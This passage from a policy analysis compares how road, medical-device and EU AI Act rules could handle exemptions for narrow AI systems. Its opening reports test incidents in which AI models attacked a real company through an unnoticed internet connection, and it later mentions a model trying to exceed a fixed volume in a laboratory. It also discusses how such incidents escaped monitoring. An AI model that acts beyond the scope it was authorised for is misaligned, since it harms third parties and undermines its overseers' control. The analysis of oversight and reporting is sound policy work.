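The bill's plan to remove the capacity for what Senator Bernie Sanders's office calls "unauthorized cyberattacks" fits these incidents poorly. The models had permission to break into a fictional company, and the same action became unauthorised when the company turned out to be real. No one can remove only the unauthorised version from a model, so the agency would have to remove the skill altogether, and the model could then no longer test a bank's defences at the bank's request.

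### Checking what a system can reach

A drafter might respond by exempting security tests only if they run without internet access. Anthropic's tests would have met that condition on paper, because its instructions ruled out internet access and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. A useful condition would require someone to try to connect to the outside from inside the test environment before each series of tests, and to stop the tests if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic lists a careful check of every route to the internet among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

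It also mentions monitoring the tests as they run. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until it went looking in late July. The two affected organisations it had reached before publishing its account had not noticed anything. Inspecting a sample would probably not have helped, because the incidents involved only 6 of the 141,006 runs reviewed. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic identified all three incidents within two days of starting its review, so searching every record is evidently feasible.

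Reporting can't be left to the developer's judgement either. Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July. Anthropic published its account within days, but Google confirmed its case only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. According to ETV Bharat, Google's position was that it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be a defensible reading of what Gemini did, but a regulator would have wanted to know in July that a testing firm used by several developers had an open connection.

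Some systems can do without network access more easily than others. A computer that times a kernel for AlphaEvolve doesn't need the internet, since the language models can run elsewhere and send it only the programs to be scored. A coding assistant that often downloads software packages would be much less useful offline, so its developer would have to list the sites it may visit. Isolation also doesn't prevent a system like AlphaEvolve from speeding up AI training, because an engineer copies the winning program out of the isolated machine and uses it.

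## Automated driving: approval tied to stated conditions

Self-driving cars, which Scher and colleagues' treaty would exempt, make thousands of decisions on every trip without human approval. Road regulators approve this autonomy only for conditions the manufacturer has stated, and they require the car to respond when those conditions end.

### The operational design domain

The J3016 standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) defines the six levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted. At Level 0 the person does all the driving, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, according to The Star's *UN* (2024), the driver isn't driving while the system is on but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't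 need a driver ready to step in quickly, at least within limited areas, and a Level 5 car is fully autonomous.

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the car can drive itself. A Level 4 car drives itself under stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, while a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere a person could. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace and a taxi that uses motorways can both be Level 4, so an exemption that copied the levels without the conditions would treat them alike.

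Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to new UN rules, says a manufacturer has to describe the system's domain, including geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other traffic.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed within a lane for long periods, only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also limits the system to 130 km/h. The ban and the barrier prevent most of the hardest situations. People still sometimes walk on motorways after a breakdown, so the regulation requires the system to anticipate pedestrians.

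The regulation also distinguishes between the maximum speed the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions and the maximum the system sets for itself, based on the weather and what its sensors can currently detect. The permitted speed therefore falls in fog without anyone amending the approval.

When the car reaches the edge of its domain, such as a motorway exit, roadworks or missing lane markings, it prompts the driver to take over. It also switches off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can mean stopping. The driver can override the system at any time. These requirements fit Level 3, because the driver remains the fallback.

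### From 60 to 130 km/h

When Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, it limited lane keeping to 60 km/h, roughly the speed of heavy motorway traffic. In June 2022, the UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted a proposal to raise the limit to 130 km/h and add provisions for changing lanes, responding to emergency vehicles and collecting data, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks these rules. The changes took effect in January 2023.

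Raising the system's maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h greatly expanded what it could do, since a car at 130 has about 4.7 times the kinetic energy it has at 60, but it did not change the level of automation. The regulators also permitted more manoeuvres and added requirements in return. Honda and Mercedes-Benz had put only small numbers of such cars on the road by mid-2022, so the regulators probably relied more on engineering arguments than on accident records.

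Wider permission is also visible in the approval marking. The first two digits of an approval number identify the version of the rules that applied when the authority issued it, and a system that can change lanes has the letters "LC" in its approval mark. An exemption for AI could easily do the same. A laboratory's certificate could name the instruments its model may operate, and an inspector could compare that list with the instruments in the room.

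### Updates that affect an approval

In much of the world, an authority tests and approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Software complicates this because manufacturers now send over-the-air updates, which sometimes add functions to cars that customers already own. According to Zastrow's (2021) presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, UN Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its approval.

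The regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for determining which of its software updates affect a vehicle's approval. Before an authority approves a vehicle, the manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, explains that the manufacturer must be able to prove at any time which version runs on which type of vehicle, and whether an update affects the approval. If an update doesn't affect it, the manufacturer records that finding and releases the software. Otherwise, it has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. The certificate for the update system lasts at most three years, so the manufacturer has to prove periodically that it still assesses updates properly.

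Some changes are easy to classify. A new font on the navigation screen doesn't affect lane keeping, but a higher top speed clearly does. A retrained neural network that recognises lane markings is harder to classify, because it adds no function but may respond slightly differently on every road. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to conclude that nothing important has changed, and an audit of its procedures won't catch every case where this biases its judgement.

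This rule would trigger a new review when a system changes, which an exemption by field does not do. If a drug-discovery model were approved as an adviser, connecting it to a robot would clearly affect that approval. Regulation 156 puts the duty on the manufacturer because car owners rarely modify their own steering systems. In a laboratory, the duty would have to fall on the company that connects the equipment.

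According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that auditors examine how a company manages its AI, including its training data, testing and control of changes, so that regulators would not have to re-approve model updates. This could work well for frequent improvements within an approved domain, and medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. It would work poorly for an update that widened the domain, because even a well-run company might ask to do something too dangerous.

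### The new UN regulation

Regulation 157 covers one function on one kind of road. In June 2026, the forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including those in cars without ordinary driver controls. The rules come in two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, such as the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

The text for the second group is a global technical regulation, which countries can incorporate into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the forum's members established it on 24 June, with support from the United States, China and the European Union. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator, explains that a country may decline to incorporate the regulation if it gives written reasons. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not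 adopt the regulation as law.

The other text, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that it would take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected, so it will probably take effect in late January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) had reported in June that this would take about a month.

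Both texts rely more on a safety case than on fixed tests. The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk within its domain, and run a safety management system with internal and external audits throughout the vehicle's life. After the cars go on sale, it must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities, and update its account of the hazards with what it learns. The cars must record data that investigators can retrieve.

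Regulation 185 requires at least the safety of a "competent and careful human driver", a standard that the UK's Department for Transport also favours. None of the texts sets a numerical limit on crashes. The department's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that people in its workshops often found a similar phrase somewhat ambiguous. A regulator can apply such a standard to very different cars, but it needs enough expertise to reject a well-written safety case that is wrong. British law also requires the transport secretary to assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

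Newer designs may make that judgement harder. Some developers now use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from detecting what is on the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such models depend less on detailed maps but are difficult to inspect, which complicates accident investigations. A car that needs a detailed map can't easily drive itself beyond the mapped area. Without that need, a software restriction may be the only thing keeping the car inside its approved area.

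### California and Cruise

California regulates driverless taxis through permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. An applicant for deployment must state its cars' operational design domain, the conditions they are designed to drive themselves in, and certify that they can't drive themselves outside it. To add areas, road types or higher speeds, the company must apply to amend the permit. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it considers the cars unsafe or finds that the company has misrepresented safety information.

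Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a 2021 deployment permit that covered parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let it charge for rides across the city at all hours. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the California DMV's request to halve its fleet. This limited the deployment without changing what any single car could do.

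On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was designed to pull the car over after one.

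The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators and that a bad internet connection had probably interfered. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof of deliberate deception at those meetings, but blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

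Cruise stopped all its driverless operations two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

The accident happened on a city street inside the approved domain, so the stated conditions did not prevent it. The vehicle then injured the pedestrian further with a manoeuvre that engineers had intended as a safe response. An exempted laboratory's fallback would need scrutiny too, because cutting the power halfway through a reaction can be more dangerous than finishing it.

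The DMV's power to suspend Cruise's permit limited the harm, and the DMV could use that power immediately because Cruise needed the permit to operate. A company that believes the Sanders and Casar bill does not cover its narrow system would have no permit for a regulator to suspend.

A software fix can also reach a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 driverless cars whose software could let them pass a stopped school bus while its lights were flashing. A recall in the United States is a formal notice of a safety defect and doesn't require bringing the cars in. Waymo had already updated them remotely in November. Austin's school district reported more illegal passes after the update, so recertification after a fix should include evidence from the field that the fix worked.

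### Stated conditions outside driving

Stated conditions transfer well to a closed-loop laboratory and much less well to a model that only produces research.

| | Lane-keeping car | Closed-loop laboratory | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it may run** | Divided roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists | One building, with listed instruments | Any computer that holds a copy |
| **Limit on what it does** | 130 km/h, or less in poor conditions | Temperatures, volumes and a list of materials | A subject, such as chemistry |
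| **Sign that it is leaving its domain** | Poor visibility or missing lane markings | A temperature reading or an unlisted bottle | Nothing that a sensor can measure |
| **Fallback** | Ask the driver, then stop | Put the equipment in a safe state | Stop the model, although people may already have its output |

Anyone can check whether a motorway has a barrier, but chemistry has no boundary that can be checked this way. Someone designing a battery and someone making a poison might ask how a compound breaks down in exactly the same words. A developer could train a second model to flag questions outside the permitted subject, but its mistakes would be hard to count, because experts may disagree about where the subject ends. Automated cars also use neural networks to detect the road, but an inspector can compare the networks' output with the road itself.

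Driving also has an unusually good measure of harm. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the department notes that it may not apply to other operators. The comparison is still useful because people drive on similar streets and have similar crashes, and there are records of both their driving and their crashes.

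The 56.7 million miles Waymo studied are too few to show much about deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have had fewer than one fatal crash, on average, over the same distance.

Other systems accumulate evidence far more slowly. By a common statistical rule, if an accident hasn't happened in *n* independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. If all 480 of Ginkgo's plates had run without a dangerous accident, the rate could still be as high as about one in 160 by this rule. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million would take three million clean runs, or about 3,000 years at Ginkgo's pace. A research model doesn't even have an agreed unit to count, and someone the developer has never met could cause harm with a dangerous design years later.

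Near misses can fill part of the gap. European Commission researchers tested possible signs of crash risk on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A laboratory could similarly report how often its model asked for an unlisted material or tried to exceed a fixed volume, as GPT-5 once did at Ginkgo. Nobody yet knows how well these counts predict accidents, but a sudden rise would be a good reason for an inspector to visit.

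Incident reporting is easier to apply to exempted AI, because it doesn't require a rate. NHTSA already collects incident reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 it sought to renew the requirement in a streamlined form. A company has trouble hiding a car crash for long, because a crash usually leaves witnesses and a damaged vehicle, but software incidents can pass unnoticed, as they did at two of the organisations that Claude reached. A reporting duty for exempted AI would therefore need to give the regulator access to the original logs. Similar access would have helped the DMV when Cruise was describing its video.

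## Medical devices: changes approved in advance

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, no earlier device could make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. The exemption for medical technology in Scher and colleagues' treaty would presumably cover IDx-DR simply because it is a medical device. The FDA allowed it to operate autonomously only on certain patients, with one camera model and trained staff. Since then, the agency has started approving some software changes before manufacturers make them.

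### Reading the retina without a clinician

More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to diabetic retinopathy each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). IDx-DR, the system tested in that trial, lets staff at an ordinary doctor's office do the screening.

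An operator takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are usable and prompts the operator to take new ones if they aren't. Another looks for specific signs of disease, such as bleeding and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and combines them into a single result. The doctor receives an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

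Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system in 2017 on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. A professional photographer then took a fuller set of images of each patient, and experts graded them without seeing the program's result. The researchers could compare the program's results with the experts' grades for 819 patients.

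| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR positive** | 173 | 65 |
| **IDx-DR negative** | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustments, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of the patients with disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were 85% and 82.5%. The sensitivity figure is uncertain because it is based on only 198 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. It would have been 80.7% if the program had been wrong about all of the forty additional patients who lacked a complete expert grading. The program's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it.

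Most of the missed cases were less urgent. The program caught 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger, according to the experts who read the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. The comparison is rough because those studies involved different patients, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a clinician would have made the screening more accurate.

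An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a stricter comparison, since the experts in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as the program did. They also cite less selective recruitment of patients and photographs taken by novices. A regulator relying on the laboratory result would have expected the program to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics.

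A narrow program also has a drawback when no specialist looks at the photographs, because it can miss signs of other diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the program flagged only five of them. It was not built to look for glaucoma, but a specialist examining the same eyes might well have noticed the sign.

### The conditions in the approval

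*IDx-DR*, from the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision. The FDA approved the IDx-DR program for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. Only a physician can buy or order it. The manufacturer has to provide operator training and test how well it works. The label warns against using the program to look for any other disease.

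The label also tells physicians to review the results and advise patients about referrals. So the program only interprets the photographs on its own. One person takes them, and another decides what to do after the program has interpreted them. These conditions closely match those of the trial, so the evidence applies to the product as doctors are supposed to use it.

The FDA also required a protocol specifying how large a software change would need a new submission, called a 510(k). In a 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency cleared new submissions from the company in June 2021 (FDA (2021)) and June 2022 (FDA's *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022)).

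### How a change control plan works

A manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA before any change that affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with new data, this could mean a submission for every significant update. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the agency's earlier guidance, explains that this section lets a manufacturer skip the new submission if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised. The FDA calls this plan a predetermined change control plan and reviews it along with the device. The plan is optional.

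FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and what results they must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

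In a webinar on the previous edition, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancer with the help of a drug (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*). The system's plan lets the manufacturer make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer retrains the software, finds that it is 20% faster and equally accurate, and releases it without a new submission. The manufacturer would need a new submission to make the software work with a different dosing schedule for the drug, because the plan didn't include that change.

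In the December 2024 edition, the FDA described changes that might suit a plan, including retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and adjusting a device for a particular group of patients. The agency recommended that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer could test. It was willing to consider software that updates itself, but suggested that manufacturers set limits on those updates. As of November 2024, it had not authorised any self-updating device, according to Healthcare Dive.

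Section 515C excludes changes that take a device outside its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use a plan to turn an eye test into a heart test. Updates that fail the planned tests aren't covered either. A manufacturer that departs from its plan would generally be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which the FDA can have seized. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission, because otherwise a company whose update failed a test could make the test easier.

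Under the UN rules on vehicle software, the manufacturer decides whether each update affects the vehicle's approval. A change control plan settles much of that question before the company has a finished update it wants to sell. The company still runs the tests and judges whether it has followed the plan, so the regulator depends on honest records.

One company has already used a pre-approved plan to update Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on test data from patients whose scans were not used in the retraining. The company also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients, because an overall average could have hidden a decline in a small group.

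### Three changes to an eye-screening device

Suppose a company sells a device with the same label as IDx-DR, and the FDA has authorised a plan that lets the company retrain the software on photographs from the approved camera.

| Change | Does it need a new submission? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the software, and it passes the planned tests | No | The FDA has already reviewed both the change and the tests |
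| The company adds a second camera | Yes, because this plan does not include it | The label names one camera, and different photographs could change the accuracy |
| The software orders referrals without a clinician | Yes | The software would take over a decision that the label leaves to a physician |

The retraining could change every number in the model, yet it needs no submission because the program's job stays the same and the tests measure how well it does that job. The tests would be less reliable if the company reused the same photographs for ten successive updates, because it could end up choosing the version that happened to suit those photographs. In their webinar, FDA staff list keeping test data separate as one of the topics a protocol should cover.

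The company could have put the second camera in its plan. In the 2024 edition, the FDA said most changes to a device's approved indications would be hard to assess in advance, but adding a compatible device might be an exception. That is reasonable for a newer model that takes nearly the same photograph, but less so for a camera that captures less of the eye. Digital Diagnostics, which now sells IDx-DR as LumineticsCore, has paired an improved version of its software with a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one photograph of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023, with FDA advice on its design, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

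Letting the software order referrals is technically the smallest change, since a programmer could probably write it in a day. It could also help patients whose doctors forget to refer them. But it gives the software authority to act. If the FDA regarded this as a new intended use, section 515C would keep it out of any plan. Even if the FDA regarded it as the same use, this plan doesn't mention it, so the company would need a submission if the change could significantly affect safety.

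It plausibly could. In the trial, 65 of the 238 positive results were wrong, so more than a quarter of automatic referrals would have sent people to a specialist for a disease they didn't have. The specialist would catch the error before treating anyone, but other patients might wait longer. Missing the disease is a more serious error. A doctor who hears that a patient has blurred vision can refer the patient despite a negative result, whereas the software sees only the photographs. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, so it doesn't show how the software would do without that doctor.

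A clinic could make much the same change without the manufacturer. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* describes how LumineticsCore sends its results directly to a patient's electronic record. Staff could set the records system to issue a referral whenever a positive result arrives. The manufacturer would have changed nothing, so its plan would not apply. As with the enzyme model that a general agent calls, a duty on the developer alone would not cover whoever connects the model to another system.

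### Evidence from devices in use

The FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Relatively few have change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one, 15 of them in radiology. The agency didn't finish its first guidance on these plans until December 2024, which may partly explain the low figure. Some manufacturers may also not want to change their software. The number of plans doesn't show how often companies use them or whether the tests have ever stopped a bad update.

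A device can also get worse without any update. If a clinic buys new lights or begins treating older patients, its photographs may no longer resemble those in the training data. Engineers call this data drift. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device discusses plans for detecting it, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Outsiders would often struggle to check the results. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity, so for most devices, a researcher who found poor results in one racial or ethnic group couldn't tell from the summary whether they had always been poor.

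Because IDx-DR works autonomously, its missed diagnoses are harder to monitor than its false alarms. If it wrongly reports disease, a specialist examines the patient and finds the mistake, but if it wrongly clears someone, nobody reviews the photographs and the patient isn't screened again for a year. A company that learned only from specialists' reports would have a good estimate of false alarms but almost no information about missed disease, which is the more dangerous error.

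Recall figures have the same weakness. The FDA's database pages for each type of device, such as the *TPLC* page for retinal software, list approvals, reported harm and recalls. But a company can recall a device only after somebody notices a fault. Clinics will quickly report a program that crashes, while a patient who loses some sight years after a negative result may never suspect the program. A clean recall record would therefore be weak evidence that a screening device still worked well.

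A company could find missed disease by having specialists examine a random sample of the patients it had cleared. In the trial, 25 of the 581 negative results were wrong, or about 4%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain about 13 missed cases. If the error rate doubled, it would contain about 26, a large enough difference to notice, and 300 examinations are affordable for a widely used product. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. It also describes an unusual arrangement in which the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Liability gives the company a financial reason to look for errors, but mainly those a patient could trace to the program.

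### Generative and agentic devices

IDx-DR can give a doctor only a few possible outputs, so researchers could count how often each was right, whereas a generative model can write almost anything. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for public comment. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, but the head of the agency's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

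The paper proposes judging a device's risk on two scales, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. One runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Calculating a risk score would sit low on the autonomy scale. Prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders would sit at the top, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). An eye-screening device that began ordering referrals would move up the autonomy scale while staying in the same field of medicine. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports combining the two scales but wants refinements. Its support suggests that industry doesn't think regulating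 autonomy is unworkable.

So far, the FDA has encouraged generative products that keep a doctor involved. In 2026, it gave Breakthrough designation to at least two systems that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not allow a company to sell the product.

Nobody can test every question a person might put to a generative device, so the agency is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, and the developer would then confirm its performance on real or realistic cases. One option is to run the device alongside normal care without letting its output affect any patient. The comparison with doctors has limits because a device can change after it passes its tests. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical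 Devices* (2026) notes that many generative devices run on another company's model, which that company may update after the device is on sale.

Such an update would fit badly into a change control plan, since the manufacturer can't describe a change that its supplier hasn't announced. If the supplier agreed, the manufacturer could keep a fixed version of the model and test each replacement before switching. It would also have to control changes to prompts, guardrails and the logic that coordinates the device's steps, since all of these can alter the device's behaviour. A change to that logic could remove a human check even if the model stayed the same. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper also addresses agentic systems and raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying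 model after a device goes on sale.

The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This seems sensible for a program that drafts X-ray reports, because radiologists correct the drafts and the manufacturer can count the corrections. It seems much riskier for a device that clears patients by itself, because monitoring is least likely to find its worst mistakes.

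The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November 2026 (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). It has made AI a priority for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that it has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). If they are right, the FDA could keep approving software that advises doctors but might need new powers from Congress to regulate software that replaces them.

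## The EU AI Act: an exemption for narrow tasks already in law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many fields with one set of rules, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems because their task is narrow. The Act does not ban these systems, so the exemption frees them from regulatory duties. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, working in a named field such as medicine can free a system from restrictions. The Act instead applies its strictest duties to listed uses in named fields, unless the system's part in a decision is small enough for Article 6(3) to exempt it.

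### How Article 6(3) works

The Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs a third-party assessment under EU product law. In the second, its provider (usually the company that develops it) intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Companies may sell a high-risk system only if it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

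Article 6(3) applies only to the Annex III list. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
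- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret these conditions. A system that meets one condition needs no separate risk test, but providers must read the conditions narrowly. A program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but one that scores the applications does not, because the score could sway the person reading them. Showing a benefits official the relevant law is preparatory work, but recommending an outcome for the case is not.

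"Narrow" therefore describes a system's role in a decision, not its field. A model that only scores people's creditworthiness is narrow AI by any ordinary definition, but it gets no exemption because lenders rely on the score.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. The Commission's draft gives the example of a program that checks hiring decisions for departures from past practice. The program might qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

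Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. They must document their reasoning before releasing a system, register the system in an EU database, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. Under the draft, providers would describe the system's intended purpose, explain why it would otherwise be high-risk, identify the condition it meets, and explain why it does not profile anyone. The draft has no separate heading for the equipment a system can operate or for who supervises it, although a good description of the purpose would include both. Authorities can overrule a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

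The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the exemption and the profiling exception unchanged. It also kept the duties to document and register, but cut two items from the register entry. Its main change was to delay the high-risk rules, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The delay also covers Article 6, so nobody has practical experience yet of how well the exemption works.

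### Whether autonomy or tools affect the exemption

*Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but sets no level at which stricter rules begin. The European Commission says in its draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's use is on the Annex III list. A company can't take a CV-ranking program off the list by having a manager approve each ranking. This is sensible, because approval easily becomes a formality, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

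Autonomy matters indirectly once a provider claims the exemption. The last three conditions presuppose that a person makes the decision, and the first excludes value judgements that would influence it. So an exempt system can't decide anyone's case, but it can do its small task without supervision. For example, a program that files documents overnight in an empty office could be exempt even though it would be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only observes.

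None of the conditions mentions tools. Two sorting programs could qualify on the same grounds even if one could write only to a single folder and the other could also open the office's email and case database. The second could do much more damage if it malfunctioned or somebody gave it new instructions.

The draft partly addresses this by assessing connected systems together. If several AI systems jointly have a material influence on a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system, and a component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. This resembles the rule suggested earlier for an enzyme model that a general agent uses.

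The draft is inconsistent about how far the rule extends. One paragraph applies it to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, but another appears to deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. On the second reading, a program that detects duplicate university applications could lose its exemption because an agent had used it to tidy an archive. The first reading is more reasonable, and the Commission should clarify in the final guidelines which one it means.

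Even the broader reading would not cover a robot laboratory that makes new materials, because none of the eight areas includes it. A company could stop asking its chemist to approve each synthesis without taking on any duties under Annex III. The laboratory might still be high-risk under the rules on products, if its AI were a safety component of a machine that needed third-party assessment. But the Omnibus has removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, which are to apply by August 2028, to the EU's machinery regulation.

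### Where the Act does name autonomy and tools

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". A model can fall into this group if it crosses a set threshold or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria for designation, listed in Annex XIII, include "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to", as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act.

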